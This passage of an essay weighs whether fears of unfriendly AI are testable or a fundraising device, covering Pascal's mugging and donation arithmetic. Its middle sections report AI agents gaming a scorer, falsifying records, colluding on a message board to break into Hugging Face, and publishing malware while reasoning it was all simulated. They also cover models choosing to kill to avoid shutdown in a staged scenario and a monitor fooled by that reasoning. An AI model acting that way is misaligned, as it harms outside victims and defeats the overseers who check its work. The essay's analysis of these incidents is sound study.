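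Barnett and colleagues' best argument responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI's friendly talk is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to talk that way. They reply that one could be equally suspicious of anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but this is implausible without some specific sign of malice. Millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations that training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory that can explain away that much good behaviour can explain away anything.

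### Replies

One reader distrusted the essay because its writers make their living by speeding up AI. Another replied that Yudkowsky's institute depends just as much on people fearing AI. Neither point shows whether the argument is sound.

A better reply is that two of the essay's complaints are hard to reconcile. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory makes no testable predictions, but also that it "would most naturally predict" AIs that plot against us, which we don't see. If nothing could contradict the theory, well-behaved chatbots don't contradict it either. Perhaps Barnett and colleagues mean that the theory did predict something and that its defenders reinterpreted it afterwards. They do accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee language models that were so easy to make friendly, and then insisting that their theory had always allowed for them. That would be a fault in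 how people have defended the idea, and its defenders could correct this by stating their predictions in advance.

Whether a forecast can be tested also depends on which forecast it is compared with. Suppose two engineers agree that a reservoir will fill over the winter but disagree about whether the dam will hold once it is full. The rising water doesn't show which of them is right, so the optimist's forecast is as untestable as the pessimist's. The same is true of the forecast that superintelligence will arrive and turn out safe. So the fair criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares is that they are nearly certain of something that is very hard to check. But the engineers could also inspect the dam for cracks, and researchers can do something similar with existing AIs.

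The cookie argument is weaker than it looks, because nobody spent months adjusting the coworker's brain until he brought cookies, and because we already know a great deal about what people are like. Training directly targeted the AI's good manners in conversation, so we learn more by watching what it does in a long task where doing well conflicts with behaving well.

The distinction between human and alien failings matters less for the term "unfriendly AI" than for the book's argument. The LessWrong wiki's definition depends only on an AI's power and goals, so a powerful AI with Hitler's goals would count as unfriendly, however human those goals were. Barnett and colleagues may have damaged the book's explanation of how AIs go wrong, but they haven't shown that AIs with human failings would be safe. They argue that people who favour making humans more intelligent should accept AIs that are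 morally similar to humans. That is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky and Soares, though its strength depends on how similar the AIs really are.

Their strongest technical objection is to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network that produces the behaviour. They think a child's upbringing is a closer parallel. Someone raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral, for example, will very probably think so too. This is a good reason to expect training to work better than evolution did, but it doesn't guarantee that what the trainers reward is what they want.

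The two sides also disagree about learning from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people can test their methods only on AIs too weak to win a fight against humanity, and that the methods must then work the first time on an AI that could win. Barnett and colleagues reply that they expect a long period in which AIs are like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, and that people can see problems and fix them during it. They add that this is how AI companies made language models so much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Who is right therefore depends on whether AIs in this period misbehave openly enough for people to learn from it, and the incidents of 2026 are some evidence on that.

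### Two forecasts and how they have fared

In 2012 Karnofsky gave odds of over 90 percent that the institute's concept of "Friendly" versus "Unfriendly" goals would seem "essentially nonsensical, irrelevant and/or unimportant" from "the standpoint of the relevant future". He gave no date. He separately gave odds of over 90 percent that an AI built to be Friendly would turn out badly.

Karnofsky doubted that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. He thought that specialized AI tools might first improve people's ability to prepare for it, or change the world so much that any theory worked out beforehand would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Even if there was a jump, he thought that making an AI competent might also make it friendly. As far as he could tell, programmers judged Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, by whether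 it gave the answers a well-informed human would, and Apple's assistant Siri by whether it was helpful. By that kind of standard, an AI that counted as intelligent would already do roughly what people wanted.

This forecast looks good for the institute's theory, since companies don't build today's AIs by writing down a Friendly goal and proving it correct, but it looks poor so far for the distinction. AI companies now test for dangerous behaviour before they release a model, under the name of alignment, and they publish investigations when the tests miss something. Karnofsky was half right that friendliness would come with competence, since training a chatbot to be useful does make it mostly pleasant and cooperative. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were very competent and still misbehaved. He may yet be right about a more distant future, but at odds of over 90 percent,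 one would expect the distinction to be fading by now, and people pay far more attention to it than they did in 2012.

In 2016, Yudkowsky told Caplan that he would be "pretty shocked" if "life as we know it" was still going on two years after an AGI passed an unrestricted Turing test. He offered this forecast "in terms of falsifiability", so he evidently thought the idea should be open to some sort of test. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden machine and tries to tell whether it is human. Yudkowsky specified a "no-holds-barred" version covering every human ability that a judge could test in an hour's conversation. He added that he would be pretty shocked if the world even lasted long enough for an AI to pass such a test. He thought an AI would have to be strictly superhuman to pass as human, presumably because it would need all of a person's abilities and also the ability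 to fake being human in other respects.

This test is much harder than the usual one, in which ordinary judges chat for a few minutes. By late 2026, AIs outdo most people at much of what Yudkowsky's judge could ask about, and the judge might catch one more easily by how much it knows than by any gap in its knowledge. It is unclear whether any would last the full hour. Even if a system passed on the last day of 2026, the two years would run until the end of 2028, so the main forecast has not yet come true or failed. The stronger remark is already doing worse, because it becomes less plausible each year that AIs get closer to passing while ordinary life goes on, and it would be proved false on the day one passed.

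Neither forecast is easy to score. Karnofsky gave a probability without a date. Yudkowsky gave a two-year period, but "pretty shocked" isn't a numerical probability and "life as we know it" could be interpreted broadly. Still, his comment counts against the claim that his side never makes claims that events could contradict.

### An invented emergency

Two of the examples in the book's appendix come from 2025. According to the list that Barnett and colleagues quote, Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail and scheming, and several AI models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. The second example took place in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, so nobody was in danger.

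The choice to kill fits one part of the definition, because the models did harm to stay in operation, as one would expect from instrumental convergence. But the experimenters wrote the scenario, so the result provides little evidence of how often a model would face such a choice or what it would do if it believed the victim was real. The models may also have chosen to kill because the story seemed to be heading that way. Incidents in which models harmed real companies are better evidence, and there were several in 2026.

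### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had got in. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but hundreds of them together attacked Hugging Face. The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

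Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible because the flaw in the software couldn't be exploited. These exercises had been included in ExploitGym by mistake. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one of them reasoned. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

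The agents didn't need Hugging Face to get the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. But they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they put most of their effort into finding a way to deceive the scorer, and they hoped Hugging Face would contain clues about how it worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flag.

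The investigators had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The classifier could assign each agent several motives. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or in other agents' work on the exercises, 66 in getting shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping their peers. When it had to choose one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or other agents' work for about 30 percent. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, but their own reading of the transcripts was consistent with them.

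This is close to the harm through indifference that Yudkowsky described to Reeves in 2000. The agents were trying to pass a test and had no hostility toward Hugging Face, whose computers seemed likely to contain something useful. The 66 agents that sought credentials and infrastructure also fit instrumental convergence fairly well, but the evidence is imperfect because they were in the middle of a hacking exercise and would naturally consider hacking as a way to get things.

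The agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When a third proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, a fellow agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the time, over 90 percent quickly joined the attack. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

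They were more considerate toward each other. Several agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own exercise, because the results would help the others cheat. One that still had a large budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This looks more like loyalty to a group, a human motive, than like the reasoning of a paperclip maximizer, so Barnett and colleagues could cite it in support of their view. But the group excluded the people running the test and the company the agents were robbing.

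Yudkowsky had also told Caplan that a paperclip maximizer would hide its real thoughts from its programmers. The evidence on this is mixed. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, though as far as METR could see, this happened only in small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to fool people. The investigators could not rule out having missed better forgeries. The agents made little attempt to disguise their reasoning, which is how the investigators learned so much about their motives.

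Cotra, one of the investigators, took a more alarmed view than the report's. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she gave her personal view that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and were after the answers. She now worries that agents could form a hidden group inside an AI company, recruit newer models, and gain control as the company hands them more of its work. She thought that agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. She wrote that the agents in July weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but could easily have tried harder if they had been worried about human investigators instead of a scorer. That is plausible, but "50%" compares the incident with an endpoint that nobody has seen, so the figure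 is better read as a measure of her surprise.

The investigation had serious limits. It covered only activity up to 13 July, though agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after that. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although that model had taken part in a small way. OpenAI could also redact the report. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader said that no other industry would call such a report independent. Another blamed the exercises, saying that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to exploit as intended and that impossible tasks are a well-known way to make agents cheat. A third thought that people had long predicted clever, deceptive pursuit of an uninteresting goal, but only "in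 the macro", and admitted to not having forecast the details accurately. This seems a fair assessment of the theory, which correctly predicted the general pattern but not that agents would recruit each other for self-sacrifice.

### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Each model was doing a fictional hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The incidents involved seven runs, each by a single copy of Claude working for about 10 to 34 hours.

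In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything they saw was simulated. By September it no longer trusted that explanation. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the original records and changed the evidence in front of them to see whether they acted differently. If a model had attacked only because it believed nobody was real, clearer signs that the situation was real should have stopped it.

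In the original incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the public library where most Python programmers get their code, and 15 systems installed it. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same material without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognize it as real. The model therefore seems to have believed it was in a simulation because that belief allowed it to continue the work.

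Two other models behaved differently. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped as soon as it discovered its mistake. Its stopping was partly luck, because it continued the attack in most of the researchers' reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 realized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often.

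Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign of goals beyond the task, cooperation between copies or attempts to escape oversight. Mythos 5 was also not completely indifferent to harm, since it stopped when it had proof that it was doing real harm. It resembles a person who would rather not find out whether they are causing harm, which is another human failing and a dangerous one in a system that can work for 34 hours without a break.

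The table compares these findings with the three things that matter when calling an AI unfriendly. The judgements are inferences from what the investigators reported.

| Finding | What the AI was after | Regard for people it might harm | Capacity for great harm to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's invented scenario, 2025 | Its own continued operation | Several models chose to let a human die or to kill one, in fiction | None, since the scenario was fictional |
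| Hugging Face break-in (METR) | A passing score, for itself and its peers | Occasional scruples that rarely stopped it | Could break into companies, but nothing near a threat to humanity |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | The flag in its exercise | Stopped only by unmistakable evidence of real harm | Could compromise outside systems, but far short of a threat to humanity |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | The flag in its exercise | Too little concern, but it responded to signs that it lacked permission | The same |

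None of these systems is an unfriendly AI in the wiki's sense, because none could do great harm to humanity. They are hard to classify under Yudkowsky's later definition, because their goals were not humane but were short-term, like those of the Genie, which he classed as neither Friendly nor unfriendly. The attacks were plainly unFriendly *actions* by his 2001 standard. They show that capable AIs will sometimes harm outsiders in pursuit of a goal unrelated to harm, but not that any AI has lasting aims of its own that would give it reason to fight humanity.

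### How often do models behave like this?

Most of the time AIs do what people ask without harming anybody, and Anthropic's search is some evidence of how rare the exceptions are. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other internal work for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. The scan found the same four incidents again, and no others as bad or worse. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million.

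That figure understates the risk, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to attack anyone. Anthropic's first search gives a better estimate. It covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. This rate is rough, because the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The risk is lower in ordinary conversations, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Its released products also have safeguards that were switched off in these tests.

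But the rate can be high in particular circumstances even when the average is low. Over 90 percent of the agents active on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, with no solution inside the permitted limits, and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two models tested for comparison, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30 percent of the time. Good behaviour in millions of ordinary conversations is therefore weak evidence of what the same model will do when it can't complete its task without hurting someone.

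The fall from 80 to 30 percent supports Barnett and colleagues, who expect companies to find problems and patch them. Anthropic found that training in more situations designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning, though it could not identify a single cause of the problem. The improvement is hard to interpret, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. The improvement also came late, since Anthropic's checks before release had not shown how severe the fault was, and the company learned this from break-ins at real companies. When Anthropic later tested an automatic monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

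The charge of unfalsifiability is strongest here. An AI good enough at hiding its aims would have the same record as an AI with nothing to hide, so a believer could interpret a clean record either way. Reruns like Anthropic's avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on what the AI says about itself. The researchers change one fact, such as whether the victim is real or whether anyone gave permission, and see whether the behaviour changes. A defender of the theory could make a prediction that might fail by saying beforehand which changes should make no difference to an AI with dangerous goals.

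## What is the charge that the idea is a fundraising device, and is it a good argument?

As long as a clean record can't show whether an AI is dangerous, the public has to rely partly on the judgement of people who study the question. Some of those people live on donations from readers convinced by their warnings. The clearest statement of the charge is *The Great AI Swindle* (2015), a short essay in which the writer Dylan Evans treats this as a reason to distrust the whole subject. He was answering the website Edge's question for that year, "What do you think about machines that think?"

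### Evans's essay

Evans doesn't deny that superintelligent machines could be dangerous, but he thinks many other risks this century are more pressing and more probable. He calls worrying about unfriendly AI "the smart person's Kool Aid", a kind of foolishness found only among the very intelligent.

He offers two explanations. One is narcissism, since it must be very rewarding to see yourself as one of the few far-sighted people who might save mankind. The other is money. He writes that some advocates have persuaded very wealthy benefactors that the risk is real and that the advocates themselves are best placed to reduce it. This, he says, has given them "a lucrative income stream" and produced several new organizations that draw philanthropy away from better causes. He adds that GiveWell wouldn't endorse any of them.

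Evans also attacks the reasoning. He says people who worry about unfriendly AI argue that even a very small chance of extinction justifies spending something to prevent it. He thinks the same logic would let a stranger persuade you to hand over your wallet, as in a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

Evans doesn't accuse anyone of lying in the essay, although its title suggests a swindle. He asks why "otherwise very smart people fall for this sleight of hand", which implies that they have been fooled themselves. Readers who remember only the title will think he made a stronger accusation than he did.

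### Carrico's earlier version

Dale Carrico, a teacher with a doctorate in rhetoric, had made some of the same complaints on his blog eight years earlier. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, Carrico (2007) explained that he paid attention to small groups of futurists because powerful interests could easily take over their way of talking. Two days before, he had argued with Michael Anissimov, a supporter of the Singularity Institute, who called the institute the only organization pursuing altruistic superintelligence "in a structured manner".

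Carrico replied that the institute's supporters constantly used a "5% risk" to justify "passing the collection plate", although they had made up the number and couldn't define "intelligence" or "friendliness" to outsiders' satisfaction. He left open whether they were sincere, writing that they were selling moonshine to the public, "whether earnestly or cynically", and hoped to skew budgets away from more urgent needs.

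He worried less about donations, however, than about public spending. He thought that exaggerated talk of danger helps established interests sell the public absurdly expensive centralized programmes. In the comments under *The Superlative Summary* (2007), he said that talk of existential risk was coming to resemble the language of the war on terror, and that it "facilitates endless welfare for the already rich" in the guise of defence. This charge applies more to governments and their contractors than to a small nonprofit.

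Carrico also said he couldn't rule out something like the feared scenarios. He thought people should deal with real problems such as malware and automated weapons directly, through international agreements and policing, and that talk of superintelligence added nothing to that work. This was reasonable in 2007, when the two subjects had little to do with each other. They have been harder to separate since the break-in at Hugging Face.

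### Four claims in one

The word "swindle" combines at least four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. The table lists the evidence each claim would need.

| Claim | What would support it | What Evans offers |
|---|---|---|
| The belief is false, or the danger is negligible | Reasons to think that powerful AIs won't have harmful goals, or won't be powerful enough to act on them | He says that other risks are more probable, without giving reasons or figures |
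| The advocates don't believe it themselves | Private statements or conduct at odds with what they tell donors | Nothing beyond the title |
| They believe it, but rewards have biased them | Signs that they gain by the belief, and that people who don't gain judge differently | The flattery, the income and the wealthy benefactors |
| The money would do more good elsewhere | A comparison of what the same gift would achieve in each place | GiveWell's refusal to endorse, and the comparison with Pascal's mugging |

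LessWrong readers who discussed Evans's essay when it came out noticed the gap in the first row. One wrote that the core of the argument was to go from calling the danger "improbable" to treating it as absurdly improbable, as in a Pascal's wager, without arguing that it was even improbable. Another pointed out that GiveWell endorses very few charities, so the same reasoning would condemn the Red Cross and the Salvation Army.

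The little evidence on sincerity mostly favours the advocates. A reader who had written a book on the singularity said it had earned him less than the minimum wage. Another thought very few people made a good living from the subject and most of those could have got rich faster in ordinary jobs. These are sympathizers' impressions. Stronger evidence is that the institute's staff told GiveWell in 2011, according to Karnofsky's interview notes, that they had no immediate plans for more funding. Someone running a swindle wouldn't normally say that to a charity evaluator. Yudkowsky's 2006 warning against a sudden influx of money also suggests sincerity.

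Bias is much harder to rule out. It doesn't require a large salary, because people also like being admired, and someone who gave up a better-paid career for a cause has a reason to keep believing in it. An anonymous commenter on Carrico's blog, who signed as "Utilitarian" and took existential risk very seriously, accepted this. He included Ray Kurzweil's personal and financial gains from popularizing the singularity among the "important criticisms" of the movement, and said they were relevant to bias rather than ability. But a LessWrong reader rightly said that people make plenty of mistakes without any bad motive, and that bias might come from anxiety or excitement over a clever idea instead of narcissism or greed.

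### How much does a motive matter?

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. A roofer who says your roof leaks will earn money if you believe him, but that doesn't show the roof is sound. Most people would still get a second opinion before paying, and rightly, because a motive can be a good reason to give less weight to what someone tells you.

Suppose one in five roofs on your street leaks, and roofers report every real leak. When a roof doesn't leak, a roofer with nothing to sell reports a leak by mistake 5 percent of the time, while a roofer who wants the work reports one 50 percent of the time. If a roofer says your roof leaks, the chance that it does is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × *f*), where *f* is how often he reports a leak in a roof that doesn't have one.

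If the roofer has nothing to sell, his word raises the chance of a leak from 20 percent to about 83 percent. If he wants the work, it raises the chance only to about 33 percent. If he finds a leak in every house, the chance stays at 20 percent. His word is then no evidence of a leak, but that doesn't show that the roof is sound. In the same way, by asking who benefits, Evans can at most establish that we should ignore what the advocates say about the danger. We would then return to our earlier estimate of the danger, and would need some other reason to think it small.

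We can also judge for ourselves the arguments for expecting a superintelligence to seek resources, because their soundness doesn't depend on who gets paid to repeat them. Economists and philosophers with no stake in the institute have examined these arguments and found both strengths and weaknesses.

We have to take other claims largely on trust, such as an advocate's estimate of the probability of disaster or his opinion of his own organization. Evans's suspicion is most justified in the second case. Donors needed to believe that the danger was real and that a particular group could do something about it, and the group's own members are the worst placed to judge that impartially. Anissimov's remark that only the institute was pursuing the goal in a structured manner may have been true in 2007, but it doesn't show that the institute was likely to succeed.

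The same skepticism applies to people who build AI for a living and say it is safe, so we should listen more to people who gain nothing either way or who speak against their own interests.

### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on the existence of God, because the possible reward is infinite and the stake is small. Pascal's mugging is a version of this argument in which the reward is finite. Yudkowsky named the problem in October 2007, ten days before Carrico's remark about the collection plate, and Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) presents it as a dialogue.

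In Evans's retelling, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses. The mugger keeps raising the offer and points out that there must be some chance, however small, that he is telling the truth. Suppose the wallet holds $20 and Pascal puts that chance at one in a trillion. The bet is then worth taking if the mugger promises more than $20 trillion. In general, if the wallet holds *C* and the chance of payment is *p*, the bet is worth taking for any promise larger than *C*/*p*. In Bostrom's version, Pascal hands over his wallet to a mugger who says his powers are strictly finite.

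One way out is to say that larger promises are less believable. A LessWrong reader discussing Evans proposed that Pascal can keep his wallet if the probability falls faster than the promise grows. Another replied that nothing guarantees this. Why should a promise of four times the world's annual output be less than half as likely to be kept as a promise of twice that output?

Yudkowsky's original post, *Pascal's Mugging*, makes the same problem more exact. Under some formal theories of probability, a hypothesis is less likely the longer its shortest description is. But a short description can name a gigantic number. In Donald Knuth's notation, 3^^3 means 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, or 7,625,597,484,987. Adding one more arrow gives 3^^^3, a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 3s, each the exponent of the one below. The extra character hardly lowers the probability of the hypothesis, but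 it increases the size of the promise beyond anything physical. In the version quoted by LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger wants five dollars and threatens to kill 3^^^^3 simulated people.

Almost nobody thinks you should pay. The thought experiment is troubling because the standard rule for rational choice, maximizing expected value, seems to require paying, and philosophers still disagree about how to repair the rule.

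Evans remarks that some of the argument's "most vocal proponents" were the first to identify the problem with it, and that this was no coincidence. He doesn't explain what he thinks this shows, but it doesn't fit well with the idea of a swindle, because swindlers don't usually publicize how their trick works.

### Working out the sum

Suppose a $1 million donation lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With about 8 billion people alive today, the donation saves 8 lives on average, or one for every $125,000. The charities GiveWell recommends save a life for several thousand dollars, so by this count the donation is a poor use of money.

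The estimate grows when it also counts the people who would never be born if humanity died out. If a billion people were alive at any given time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ of them, or ten thousand trillion. The same gift, funding the same work, would then save 10¹⁶ × 1/1,000,000,000 = 10 million lives, at 10 cents each.

| Cut in extinction risk from $1 million | Cost per life, counting 8 billion people | Cost per life, counting 10¹⁶ future people |
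|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $125 | One hundredth of a cent |
| One in a billion | $125,000 | 10 cents |
| One in a trillion | $125 million | $100 |
| One in a quadrillion | $125 billion | $100,000 |

Moving from the middle column to the last one divides the cost per life by 1.25 million, and this is the trick Evans has in mind when he writes of inventing billions of imaginary future people. But moving down one row multiplies the cost per life by a thousand, and nobody has measured which row is right. The figure of one in a billion is an assumption, because no experiment has shown how $1 million of research changes the chance of extinction, and no record of past extinctions allows a comparison.

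A million-dollar gift would have to save 200 lives to match a charity that saves a life for $5,000. If only living people count, the gift must cut the risk of extinction by one in 40 million. If 10¹⁶ future people count, one in 50 trillion is enough. It is hard to judge whether a research grant achieves the larger cut, but almost anything could seem to achieve the smaller one. Karnofsky complained of this in 2010, in the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit*, a short blog post about the institute. The arguments he heard for giving to existential-risk charities sounded as though they would be equally good whatever the facts about the specific proposal or the people carrying it out. Such an argument is very useful for raising money, but it can't help a donor choose between a good project and a bad one.

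The figure of 10¹⁶ is uncertain, and some advocates prefer far larger ones that include people living in other solar systems. In *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky called estimates of the number of future people "complete guesswork and speculation". He jokingly wrote 3^^^3 on the whiteboard, then settled for something like 10⁵⁰ after Yudkowsky protested that nobody could get that number.

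They also disagreed about whether bringing a life into existence is as good as saving one. Yudkowsky said the two weren't equal but differed by less than a factor of ten. His discount only raises the cost of a future life from 10 cents to at most $1. Somebody who thinks it is neither good nor bad for a new person to come into existence, a respectable view in moral philosophy, would reject the last column of the table and use the cost of saving a life in the middle column.

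A gift might also make things worse. On GiveWell's blog, a reader named Ian Turner asked what would happen if a charity set out to prevent the end of life and brought it about instead. This is plausible, since the institute hoped to build a superintelligence, and Karnofsky later argued that its attempt would very probably end in disaster. The institute's own staff told GiveWell in 2011 that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could be "dangerous". If a gift raises the risk by one in a billion, the same multiplication gives 8 expected deaths among the living, or the loss of 10 million future lives. Counting future people therefore doesn't always favour the charity, because it increases the expected harm as much as the expected benefit.

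### Do the advocates rely on tiny probabilities?

When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in 2011, he told them that some people had urged him to support it even if its chance of success was infinitesimal. He called this argument a Pascal's mugging and said he wouldn't accept it. According to his notes, which the staff had a chance to correct, they agreed and said, "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't."

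Their earlier public statements are mostly consistent with that. Carrico's complaint in 2007 was about a 5 percent risk. In 2009 Anna Salamon, who worked for the institute, closed its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with a talk on the value of rough calculations. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting live, recorded that she put the risk from AI at 7 percent and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion. She then worked out a dollar value and concluded that people should think very hard about the subject and fund AI research and the institute. The reporter thought the estimates were silly, but 7 percent of 7 billion is 490 million expected deaths, all among people alive at the time, and a 7 percent chance isn't tiny. People buy insurance against much less likely events, and one of Evans's readers on LessWrong suggested insurance as a better comparison than a mugging.

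The talk is also a good example of what Evans disliked, since the estimate and the appeal for money came from the same speaker within a few minutes. Even if the risk is 7 percent, you can't work out how far a donation to the institute would reduce it without knowing what the money would buy.

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* tries to fill that gap with a model in which donations pay for research papers, the papers convince AI researchers to take safety seriously, and the researchers then build safer systems. It acknowledges that neither the institute nor anybody else had the staff or money to produce much research or change the research culture substantially. People can at least argue about the steps in such a model and check some of them, for example by counting the papers and surveying the researchers. The last step, from more careful researchers to a lower chance of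 extinction, would still be a guess.

The number at the end of such a chain will be very small even if everything goes well, because one donor pays for a small part of a large effort. *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* argues that this is true of every large project that either succeeds or fails, and that such a project would be a Pascal's wager only if its overall chance of success were tiny.

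Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of extinction from AI is 5 percent and that $10 billion of good research would remove a tenth of it, or half a percentage point. Each $1 million, one ten-thousandth of the total, would then lower the risk by one in 2 million. On average that saves 4,000 living people at $250 each, without counting future people or relying on absurdly small odds. But if the research would remove only one ten-thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, saving a life would cost $250,000. Neither estimate of the research's effect is obviously ridiculous, and the choice between them decides whether the gift is a good use of money.

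The usual comparison is with voting. In a commentary on GiveWell's 2010 post, the philosopher Nick Beckstead noted that a voter in an American swing state has roughly a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Few people would call voting a Pascal's mugging for that reason, because the result affects so many others. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* makes the same point about larger elections, where a rule of ignoring every chance below one in a million would make voting pointless. Beckstead also considered a hypothetical effort with a one in 10 million chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point. The expected cut is one in a billion, and he found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could achieve that.

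Beckstead saw a weakness in his comparison with voting. Millions of other people will vote, whereas few were working to prevent extinction, so a donor can't count on being part of a large effort. A more serious difference is that political scientists can estimate the chance of a decisive vote from polls and past elections. Karnofsky addressed this difference in his answer, saying he would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figure. By "Pascal's mugging" he meant a case in which he has no real sense of the probability, except that it seems very low, but the stakes are so large that he seems obliged to pay.

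Beckstead replied that you can be sure a probability is above some minimum without knowing what it is. He couldn't say how likely it was that the copper market would do really well in 30 years, but he was confident that the odds were better than one in a thousand. Karnofsky said he couldn't confidently set even a minimum for the institute's chance of success. He added that someone confident that it was above 0.01 percent would reasonably come to a different conclusion.

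Karnofsky's version of the objection is much better than Evans's. It doesn't depend on anybody's motives or on the danger being improbable, and Karnofsky tells the charity that evidence about what its work achieves would change his mind. His objection also applies only to one organization at a particular time, so a donor could accept it and still give to another group with a clearer plan, or pay for research into the size of the risk.

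Advocates sometimes dismiss the mugging comparison too quickly, though. *Pascal's mugging*, an EA Forum reference entry, rightly says that some people apply the term to any case with high stakes, whatever the probability. But some arguments about the far future do rest on tiny chances. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer. Instead of claiming magic powers, the stranger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay that defends concern about AI, explains why such reasoning fails. People are very bad at judging odds of one in a sextillion, and if they acted on such odds they would have to consider every other remote possibility too, such as delaying a stranger on his way home and so changing which child he conceives.

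One of Evans's readers gave another reason for putting AI ahead of other causes. Solving poverty would still leave climate change and engineered diseases, the reader said, but a superintelligence with the right goals could deal with all of them. Another reader answered that this would persuade only people who already expected AI to improve itself very rapidly. The argument also assumes that the money would lead to a friendly superintelligence, so it does not help estimate the unmeasured quantity.

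### What surveys of experts add

In 2007 the commenter "Utilitarian" wrote on Carrico's blog that he would pay for a professional survey of what AI researchers thought, like the ones climate scientists had carried out. Another commenter, jimf, didn't see the point of putting a number on such things "except to provide a false sense of precision and certainty". Such surveys now exist, and they bear on the fundraising charge because most AI researchers don't live on donations for preventing extinction, and many have an interest in concluding that there is no such risk.

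In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, with answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

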